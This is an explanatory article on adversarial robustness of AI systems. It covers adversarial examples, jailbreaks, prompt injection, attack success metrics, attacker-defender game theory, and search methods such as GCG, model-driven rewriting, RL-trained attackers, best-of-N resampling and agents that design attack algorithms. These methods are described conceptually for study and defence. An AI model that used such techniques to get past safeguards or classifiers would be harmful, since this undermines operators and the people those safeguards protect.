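# Adversarial robustness when attackers choose where to strike an AI system

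## Attacks on AI systems and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps doing what its makers intend while someone tries to make it fail. It is a stricter requirement than reliability. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is good if the messages arrive by chance. But if a sender can find a message that gets through and send it repeatedly, the average miss rate gives little indication of how much spam the filter will stop.

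Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of these systems, and leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. Some attackers tamper with a system's training data, but the three kinds of attack below target a trained system through its inputs.

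### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes) give the wrong output. NIST traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to papers from 2004 on fooling spam filters. The modern literature starts in 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker can compute the alteration. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 but was posted later, showed this for several widely used types of classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed it for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial example".

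Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Take an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, and look for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps each of the m pixel values within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. In their best-known example, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, correctly labelled a set of ordinary pictures, then labelled every one an ostrich after changes too faint to notice.

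Random noise harms a classifier far less than changes computed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, though unevenly. Across pairs of small digit classifiers, the error rate on images made to fool the other network ranged from 2% to 87%.

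A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why such small changes suffice. Many parts of a neural network behave almost linearly, which means that they multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker may move each value by at most ε. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that its weight favours, the total shifts by εmn. A person looking at the picture notices only ε, which stays tiny, while n for a colour photograph easily exceeds a hundred thousand. The same reasoning gives a fast recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

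η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures the network's error on input x with correct label y, θ stands for the network's weights, and η is the change to add. Computing η takes only one pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images. When they mixed freshly made adversarial examples into the training data, a procedure now known as adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing (the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants). The drop to 17.9% is progress, but the test images came from the same method that had supplied the training examples.

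Attackers outside the laboratory often use less mathematics. NIST cites a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. In those 100, attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Chatbots made it possible to attack AI systems in plain language. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get help its safeguards are meant to block, and that succeeds. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never reveal the ending of a novel. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines. The customer then asks it to play a retired butler reminiscing about the case, and in that role it names the murderer. Unlike the change to an ostrich picture, the customer's request need not be small or hard to notice, because nobody else sees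 the conversation.

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

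Shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and the company denied that the jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. At the end of that month, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of the model reported so far as minor. A developer has an obvious interest in rating jailbreaks of its own model as minor, and the industry has no agreed scale that an outsider could use to check the rating.

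In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user or operator. In an early demonstration in September 2022, Riley Goodside told GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was an order to drop the translation and print a silly phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described the example the next day. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) credited Willison with the name and compared the trick to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects ordinary data. Prompt injection has much the same cause, because a language model receives its instructions and its data together as one stretch of text.

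The danger grew once models began to read web pages and email on people's behalf. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar, which could read the user's open page. Instructions hidden from the user on that page could steer the chatbot. The paper calls this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the chatbot. NIST also recognises a direct form, in which users type the overriding instructions themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), makes a distinction that is easier to apply, defining a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer and a prompt injection as an outsider working against what the user wants.

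### Threat models and levels of access

No system is robust against every attack, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. The bookshop's customer wants the ending of a novel, can change only the words of the conversation, and has an afternoon to try. Someone who plants text on a web page may want a stranger's private email, and may get no reply to show whether the attempt worked. A defence that works under one of these threat models can be useless under the other.

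The attacker's view of the model matters most for what follows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Level of access | What the attacker has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights ("white-box") | The model's design, its parameters and its internal states | Exact calculation of how each change to the input moves the output |
| Access to output scores ("black-box with logits") | Replies, plus the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Estimates of the same thing from many queries, since the scores show whether a failed attempt came close |
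| Access to generated text only | The reply itself | Trial and error, guided by the wording of replies |

Anyone who downloads an openly released model has the first level of access, and an ordinary chatbot user has the last. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can still build an attack on a substitute model with known weights and then try it on the target. This works whenever the two models share a weakness, so hiding the weights makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

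A threat model should also specify the attacker's knowledge and resources. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. That standard is demanding for a shop's chatbot but fair for a system where a single successful attack could do serious harm.

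### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of attacks, or of targets within a stated number of attempts, that succeed. The second half of that definition causes most of the trouble. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, published rates generally count goals and not attacks. A goal is one forbidden request, and it may count as met if any one of many attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

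1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 1%, this gives 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and 98% after 392.

One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which samples replies under many different settings, and 31% for a well-known rival, which computes a string of characters to append to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, while the rival had one. This difference may account for most of the gap. In their own test, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, one of the safer open models of its day. When they sampled 50 replies to each request at a highly random setting, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% from single replies to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different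 automatic judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated sampling clearly accounts for much of the success that papers credit to clever methods.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on the same model with 50 harmful requests. None succeeded when the model replied once to each. When it replied 100 times to each request, with the wording unchanged, half of the requests succeeded, according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

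The formula is a simplification. Requests differ in difficulty, and the harder ones keep the overall success rate below what the average p would suggest. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same attempt.

An attack's success rate also depends on how replies are scored. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found a 96.0% success rate when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Under the scoring model, the rate was 2.7%. Many of the replies counted as successes by the first method only translated the request back into English. The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. For example, the 160 "harmful" requests above included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

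### Where a defence can sit

Developers can place a defence in any of four places, and many systems combine several.

- In the prompt, the developer adds standing instructions, or repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the planted instructions do not have the last word.
- In training, the developer adjusts the model itself on examples of attacks until it refuses or ignores them.
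- In a safety classifier, a separate model or a probe of the main model's internal activity flags harmful exchanges, as in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, where a cheap probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier.
- In the surrounding software, the developer treats the model as an untrusted component and restricts what its output can set in motion, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an email goes out.

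### Weak points and attack directions

Suppose the bookshop's owner learns about the butler role-play. She collects a thousand role-play requests and has her chatbot trained to refuse them. The chatbot then refuses the butler request, as well as requests involving a detective, a ghost or a dying aunt.

A weak point is an input, or a family of inputs, on which a system does what its defender meant to prevent. The butler request was one. An attack direction is a family of attacks that share one route into the system, which for the butler request was role-play. Role-play is now a known direction because the owner had examples of it when she built the defence. The next customer might spell the question with scrambled letters. Another might never ask for the ending, but instead ask forty small questions about who was in the library at nine o'clock. If either succeeds, the owner has met an unforeseen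 attack, which is one from a direction that the defence was not built or trained for. An attack can be unforeseen in this sense even if the trick is old and well known.

Studies of real attempts classify them by direction of attack. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, in which people were invited to attack a model, into seven families. Impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51% of the dialogues, so a defender who trained on the most common attacks first would have started there. However, a different family had the highest success rate, at 17.2%.

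Defences are uneven in the same way. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a defence against many kinds of jailbreak and reports a separate harmfulness score for each, with 10 being the most harmful. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for requests in cipher, but was still 8 for an attack that searches at random for an effective string of characters. An attacker can rerun that search whenever the defence changes the input slightly.

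An average over all attack directions can make a defence look good even if it fails completely against one of them. Suppose a defence stops every attack from nine directions and none from a tenth. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks from each direction, the attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth direction can use only that one and succeed every time. Defenders also can't prove that no undefended direction exists. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a cipher secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that widely used machine-learning methods have no proofs of that kind. Developers therefore have to judge their defences by testing them, mostly against known attacks.

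## How choosing the target after seeing the defence helps the attacker

A defender has to move first. She writes the chatbot's instructions, trains the model and sets up the filters, and only then does anyone attack. Game theorists write this order of play as

min_d max_a L(d, a)

where d is the defence, a is the attack, and L(d, a) is the defender's loss when a meets d. The formula works from the inside out. For each possible defence, find the attack that does the most damage, then pick the defence for which that worst damage is smallest.

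Accidents call for a different formula. An engineer who guards against random faults minimises the average loss,

min_d Σ_a p(a) L(d, a)

where p(a) is the probability of fault a. By this measure, a defence that leaves one of ten equally likely directions open fails only 10% of the time. By the minimax measure, it fails every time.

The order of moves alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the bookshop's owner can seal only one of the ten directions. If the attacker had to announce his direction in advance, she would seal it and he would fail. But she has to choose first, so he picks one of the other nine and always succeeds.

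The attacker moves after the defence is set, even though the chatbot receives each request before it replies, because d stands for the whole rule that turns requests into replies, and the owner fixed that rule before the conversation began. The attacker can also observe how the rule responds during the conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a conversation as a series of rounds. In each round, the chatbot commits to a reply, and the attacker writes his next message after seeing it. If the chatbot declines a request but offers a safer tip, it avoids an immediate failure but gives the attacker another turn.

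Some researchers use the minimax formula as a training objective for two language models, one attacking and one defending. *MAGIC* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which the two models move simultaneously. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender's replies to any prompt are safe on average. *MAGIC* has the models move in sequence and claims the stronger guarantee that every reply is safe. Both guarantees depend on reaching the equilibrium. The attacking model may stop finding new attacks only because it is a poor attacker, so its failure to find them doesn't show that training has reached the equilibrium.

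### Ten directions and ten units of effort

Developers can rarely block an attack direction completely, so a more realistic example allows partial protection. In this example, the defender divides ten units of effort among ten attack directions. An attack on a direction with b units succeeds with probability exp(−b), so each additional unit cuts the attacker's chance of success by 63%.

If the defender knows which direction the attacker will use, she puts all ten units there. The attack then succeeds with probability exp(−10), or about 0.005%.

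If the defender doesn't know which direction the attacker will choose, and he can see how she has divided her effort, he will attack where her effort, b, is lowest. Her best plan is to make the lowest b as high as possible by putting one unit in each direction. The attack then succeeds with probability exp(−1), or 37%. Any other division is worse for her. For example, if she moves half a unit from one direction to another, he attacks the weakened direction and succeeds 61% of the time.

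To get back to 0.005%, she needs ten units in every direction, or 100 in all. In general, with n directions and a budget of B, the attack succeeds with probability exp(−B/n), so the budget has to grow in proportion to n to keep protection constant.

This analysis assumes that the defender's list of directions is complete. If she lists only nine of the ten, she puts no units on the tenth, and an attack from there succeeds with probability exp(0), or 100%. Raising her budget from ten units to a thousand doesn't lower that probability, because she puts every unit on the other nine.

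She can also go wrong by relying on data from past incidents. Suppose that 91% of the failures in her records came from one direction and 1% from each of the others. The division that minimises average loss puts about 5.1 units in the common direction and 0.55 in each of the rest. If future failures follow the same pattern, 6% of them get through. But an attacker who picks one of the rare directions succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 37% under the even split.

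### Which assumptions fail for AI systems

One defence often covers several directions, but the example assumes that effort in one direction does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that each unit spent on one direction also gave every other direction the equivalent of half a unit. Ten units, spread evenly, would then give each direction the equivalent of 5.5, and the attack success rate would fall from 37% to 0.4%. Even a direction missing from the defender's list would get the equivalent of five units, and attacks from there would succeed only 0.7% of the time. How far protection carries over to directions that nobody trained for therefore matters more than the size of the budget.

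The evidence that choosing the target after seeing the defence helps the attacker is mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers against an attack that computes a short string and appends it to the input. The training also protected the classifiers against a different, weaker method of building such strings. When the researchers inserted the string 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put it at the front, no model of any size resisted reliably, although they ran this resource-intensive test only once.

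Training a model to resist one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. Within ten steps, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the version with extra training. The success rate of an attack that computes a string from the model's weights rose from 36% to 67%. They attribute this to the training material, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas computed strings don't resemble anything a person would write. The result comes from a single pair of models, scored by an automatic judge, but it shows that defenders can't assume extra safety training will do no harm.

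Directions also differ in how much computation an attack needs and how much the attacker gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed for an attack to succeed on half of the requests. For the version with extra safety training, this varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. A defender who knows what each direction is worth to an attacker should put more effort into the more valuable ones. In the ten-direction example, a direction worth ten times as much as each of the others should get 2.3 more units than each of them, so that the attacker's expected gain is the same in every direction.

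The example allows the attacker only one attempt, which makes the defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who can retry. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 37% chance of success on each has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Retrying also makes it less useful for the defender to keep its division of effort secret, since an attacker who knows nothing about it can try all ten directions in turn.

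### Weakest links and layers

In the ten-direction example, the defender is only as safe as her least protected direction. Economists call this weakest-link protection. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, builds on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can combine, using the walls of a city as his illustration:

- Under *total effort*, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when the strength of a single wall depends on all its builders together.
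- Under *weakest link*, safety depends on the smallest contribution, as when the enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point.
- Under *best shot*, safety depends on the largest contribution, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each person chooses how much effort to make by weighing its cost against their benefit from a working system. Under weakest link, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by making more effort than that person. If people's costs differ, adding more people makes the system less reliable, since each newcomer may have a lower ratio than anyone before. Under total effort, adding people makes it more reliable. A company that has one team train its chatbot, another connect it to email and a third connect it to web search faces the weakest-link problem if a flaw in any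 one of these parts is enough for an attacker.

Layered defences may instead give the defender the advantage. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that this is the case for AI agents, because an attack must normally get past three layers, which label untrusted channels, recognise malicious content and intercept harmful actions. In one configuration, every attack got past the recognition layer, but none succeeded.

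But an attacker can still get past each layer at its weakest point. The same paper notes that after a refusal the model sometimes retried the same action by another route, so interception has to cover every equivalent route. In the ten-direction example, three independent layers with one unit in each direction reduce the attack success rate from 37% to 5%, but so would a single layer with three units in each direction. Layers do better than a single defence of the same total strength when their gaps differ, so that one layer covers a direction another misses. Layers built from the same collection of past attacks may well share the same gaps.

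An attacker can also decide that a target isn't worth attacking. In Varian's model of a contest, the chance that the system holds depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as possible, and the attacker keeps attacking. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

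Deterrence depends on how much computation the least demanding attack needs. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the computation needed for their weight-based attack rose 20-fold. For an attack that wraps requests in stock disguises such as role-play, it rose 2.8-fold, to about 23 trillion operations, which a single modern graphics card can do in about a second.

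### Guards who choose at random

Suppose the bookshop has two doors and one guard. If he always stands at the front, a thief uses the back door and always succeeds. If he picks a door by coin toss each morning, a thief who knows this but not how the coin landed succeeds half the time. This halves the thief's chance of success without the owner having to hire another guard or keep her policy secret.

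In the notation used earlier, the defender now chooses a probability distribution p over defences, and the attacker responds to p:

min_p max_a E_{d∼p} [L(d, a)]

The thief has to choose one a for both possible positions of the guard. If he could see the guard before choosing, he would be back to 100%. So his advantage comes from seeing the actual defence rather than the policy behind it.

Games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before acting are called Stackelberg games, and police forces have used them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe two systems: ARMOR, which set checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigned armed air marshals to flights. In such a game, each target i has a probability cᵢ that a guard covers it. The defender's expected payoff if someone attacks that target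 is

cᵢ Uᶜ(i) + (1 − cᵢ) Uᵘ(i)

where Uᶜ and Uᵘ are the payoffs with and without a guard. The attacker makes the same calculation with his own payoffs and picks the best target. The defender chooses the probabilities with his choice in mind.

Moving first does not necessarily put the defender at a disadvantage. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a finite game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender does equally well whether she commits first or both sides move at once. When interests are not directly opposed, committing first can help. In one small game they give, the leader earns 2.5 by openly committing to a coin toss between two moves, but only 1 if both players move at once.

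The case for randomising depends on conditions that hold better at an airport than for a chatbot. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) states that the attacker must plan before the defender randomly picks the day's deployment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that the defender can establish a reputation for a random policy because she has to act every day, but that attackers may see few of those days or none. An attacker who goes to the wrong terminal may also be arrested, which prevents him from trying again.

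A chatbot user whose attack fails can usually send another message. If the developer's system randomly picks a new defence for each message and each pick stops him half the time, he has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten messages. He can also design one attack that works against most of the possible defences. In a related result, Korzhyk and colleagues found that in a large class of games, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can safely use the policy designed for one who is, but that this no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets.

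Tossing a coin helps the guard because he can't stand at both doors, but randomising doesn't help a defender who can divide her effort. In the ten-direction example, she could put all ten units in one direction chosen at random, but the attacker would then find an undefended direction 90% of the time. If she splits the units evenly, he succeeds 37% of the time.

A defender can also interfere with what the attacker learns. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) analyses a game in which the attacker's advantage includes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose a few items from many. Choosing three tricks from twenty, for example, gives 1,140 combinations. The paper proposes that the defender sometimes pretend to comply but return a harmless, useless answer, so that the attacker believes he has found a weak point. In the model, this removes the combinatorial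 advantage. The bookshop's chatbot, for example, could name the wrong murderer. The tactic works only on attackers who can't check the answer, and honest customers who trigger it by mistake would also get a false answer.

### When both sides spend more

So far the attacker's and defender's budgets have been fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) consider what happens when both sides invest more. They conclude that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender in the end.

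One of their models concerns unknown flaws in software. A system has N flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are each measured in the number of flaws that they can expect to find. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has not found, so the expected number of usable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, because the two have probably found different ones. The expected number rises to 2.5 when each finds five. It then falls as the defender's discoveries increasingly overlap with the attacker's, reaching 0.9 when each finds nine and zero when each finds all ten.

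Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Two of them explain why the attacker gains at first. *Gap exploitation* means that, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find places where the defender's coverage is thin. *Aggregative success* means that success at one point is enough for a meaningful success overall, and that the attack fails if the defence holds everywhere. AI models meet both conditions whenever the attacker wants just a single harmful answer.

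The defender's eventual advantage depends on the other two. *Local defence superiority* means that where the defender has done all she can, attacks almost always fail. A correct patch for a software flaw has this property. Most defences for language models so far have not. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published ones, most with success rates above 90%, by adapting known attack methods to each. Adversarial training brought the attack success rate against Howe and colleagues' classifiers below 5%, but the rate rose again smoothly as they gave the attack more computation.

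*Defensive saturation* means that with enough investment the defender covers every point. This is possible in the software model because N is finite and nobody adds new flaws during the search. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that if the set of possible attacks is finite, the defender will almost surely cover all of it, under stated conditions on finding flaws and keeping the repairs in place. If the set is countably infinite, she can eventually cover any particular attack, but at every moment some attack remains uncovered. The paper also considers repairs that each cover a whole family of related attacks. This case is more hopeful for language models, where blocking one prompt may leave its paraphrases open.

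Existing defences leave many gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts published work on AI agents into a grid of 28 cells and finds no defence in seven of them, three of which contain documented attacks. The survey counts a cell as covered if anyone claims a defence for it, whether or not the defence works well.

Where saturation is impossible, more spending can favour the attacker indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship under missile attack. If each defensive missile has a fixed chance of missing, doubling the number of missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits. Much the same applies to a safety classifier that misses a fixed share of harmful requests. If the developer buys enough computers to screen twice as many requests, twice as many harmful ones will get through.

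The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the attacker could lose his advantage even if they fail. Howe and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how much more computation an attack needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for adversarial training. On a spam-filtering task, with models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, doubling the defender's computation forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much. So at every model size, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. The trend was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

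The comparison between model sizes was more encouraging for defenders. Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of training computation, and Howe and colleagues suggest that with sufficiently large models, attacks could eventually require more computation than defence. They are extrapolating from a single kind of defence and from classifiers, most of them much smaller than today's leading chatbots. Their suggestion also applies to an attack that the defender trained against, and the attacker may choose a different one.

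## How attackers search for weak points

An attacker who wants to use an undefended direction first has to find it. Most ways of doing so are versions of one loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps:

- *Propose*: write one or more candidate attacks.
- *Score*: run them on the target and measure how close each came to succeeding.
- *Select*: keep the most promising.
- *Update*: adjust whatever produces the candidates, so that the next batch builds on the best of this one.

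A person attacking the bookshop's chatbot by hand works the same way. He poses as a butler and as a detective, and notices that the chatbot mentioned the library to the butler before declining. He then drops the detective and asks about the library as the butler.

The loop's speed depends largely on how much the score reveals. Suppose a chatbot guards a four-digit PIN. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If he can get truthful answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is above 5,000, he needs at most 14 questions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned this method in training. It found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and working out which group held the answer.

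### Following the gradient

An attacker with the model's weights can get a very informative score. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for a short string to append to a request. The attacker first chooses how he wants the reply to begin, for instance "Certainly. The murderer is", and then searches for the string x that makes this opening most probable. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the chosen opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T, GCG minimises

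L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given everything before it. The attacker is betting that a model that has begun to comply will carry on.

The pixel attacks on image classifiers could change every input value by a tiny amount. An attacker can't do that with tokens, because no token is halfway between "butler" and "detective". The attacker also can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

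GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower L at each position in the string. These estimates are often wrong, since a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, measures the true value of L for each, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. According to Nasr and colleagues, the usual settings are 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token string.

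The search can get stuck at a string that no single swap improves. Even when it finds a string that makes the model produce the chosen opening, the attack can fail because the model then declines. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable for now and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

### Language models that rewrite attacks

One such method is modeled on evolution. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, a program keeps a database of promising attacks. Each round, the program gives a language model a few of these attacks and their results, and prompts it to write a new variant. A second model, the critic, scores the result and writes a comment on it, and the program adds good variants to the database.

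Tree search uses the same components. The program generates several rewrites of a promising attack, drops the weak ones and develops the rest further. Later methods followed two early ones, PAIR, which refines one attack over successive attempts, and TAP, which branches into several.

Searches that rewrite the prompt need only the target's replies, so an ordinary chatbot user can run them. A rewrite can also change the whole framing of a request in one step, while GCG changes one token per step.

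Their main weakness is the critic's score. GCG's loss changes with nearly every swap, but a critic can't rank fifty different attacks if the chatbot answers them all with the same one-line refusal. The critic is also a model, so a search can fool it. An attack may get a high score for a reply that only looks harmful, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

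An evolutionary search leaves the rewriting model unchanged, so everything the search learns about the target is stored in the database. Reinforcement learning instead stores what it learns in the attacking model's weights, by making choices that led to high scores more likely.

Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each target request. In each session, the attacking model made five attempts and saw the target's reply and a score after each one. The session's result was the best of the five scores. The training algorithm then compared the sessions and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favor what it had done in the higher-scoring ones.

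This takes 160 queries for each round of training on one request. The attacking model must also not refuse the task, and the researchers used one without safety training. The model learns by comparing sessions, so it learns nothing if all 32 score zero. The method therefore works best on targets that some attacks already succeed against, or with a score that rewards partial success.

### Trying at random

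The simplest search drops the last two steps of the loop. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced a version in which a program changes a request at random, for instance by shuffling letters or switching capitals, and sends it. If the reply isn't harmful, the program makes a fresh change to the original request and tries again, up to N times. The search needs only a judge that recognises success, not the target model's weights, scores for near misses or an attacking model.

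Attackers can make up for much of the method's weakness by trying many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001, that chance is 9.5% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000. An attacker who can send 5,000 messages without the provider stepping in is therefore almost certain to succeed at least once.

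For a single request, the chance of continued failure, (1 − p)ᴺ, shrinks exponentially with N. Hughes and colleagues found that over many different requests, failures shrink more slowly, following a power law in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor divides the remaining failures by a fixed factor. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The requests differ in p, and the hardest ones determine the shape of the curve.

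Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. After N attempts at each request, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and almost none with p well below it have. The share of requests that have not succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share with p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the share that have not succeeded shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵇ, which is a power law.

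For an invented example with b = ½, suppose that no request has a p above 0.003 and that the share of requests with p below x is √(x/0.003). The average p is again 0.001, but one request in ten has a p below 0.00003.

| Attempts per request | Share broken if every request has p = 0.001 | Share broken if p varies with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 77% |
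| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

In the right-hand column, a hundredfold increase from 5,000 to 500,000 attempts cuts the unbroken share tenfold, from 23% to 2.3%. This slower curve offers a defender little comfort, because an attacker may care about only one request. The chance that a single request stays unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, and the one the attacker wants may be easy to break.

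Resampling wastes the information in each failure. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacking model, with its weights fixed and the same number of queries, in two setups. The model made each attempt independently in the first setup, and saw the result of each attempt before writing the next in the second. It broke more of the test cases when it could see the results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

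### Agents that write the search algorithm

People designed all the algorithms above. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed the algorithms instead. The agents wrote GCG-type programs that searched for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves.

The researchers gave an agent a library of 33 published attack algorithms with their results, and a script that tested any new algorithm under a fixed computing budget. In most runs, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, submitted it for testing and studied the outcome. The new algorithm then joined the library.

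The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. An attack succeeded if the appended string made the model label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of these 40 requests. The agent's best algorithms from two independent runs of 100 rounds succeeded on 75% and 80%.

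Each figure is the best result from a group tested on the same 40 requests, and the agents had more entries than the published literature, which favours them somewhat. But a gap of 11 to 13 requests out of 40, found twice, is hard to explain by that alone. The published algorithms did better than the agents' on the one request used for development but much worse on the rest, so the agents' advantage came from algorithms that generalised beyond that request.

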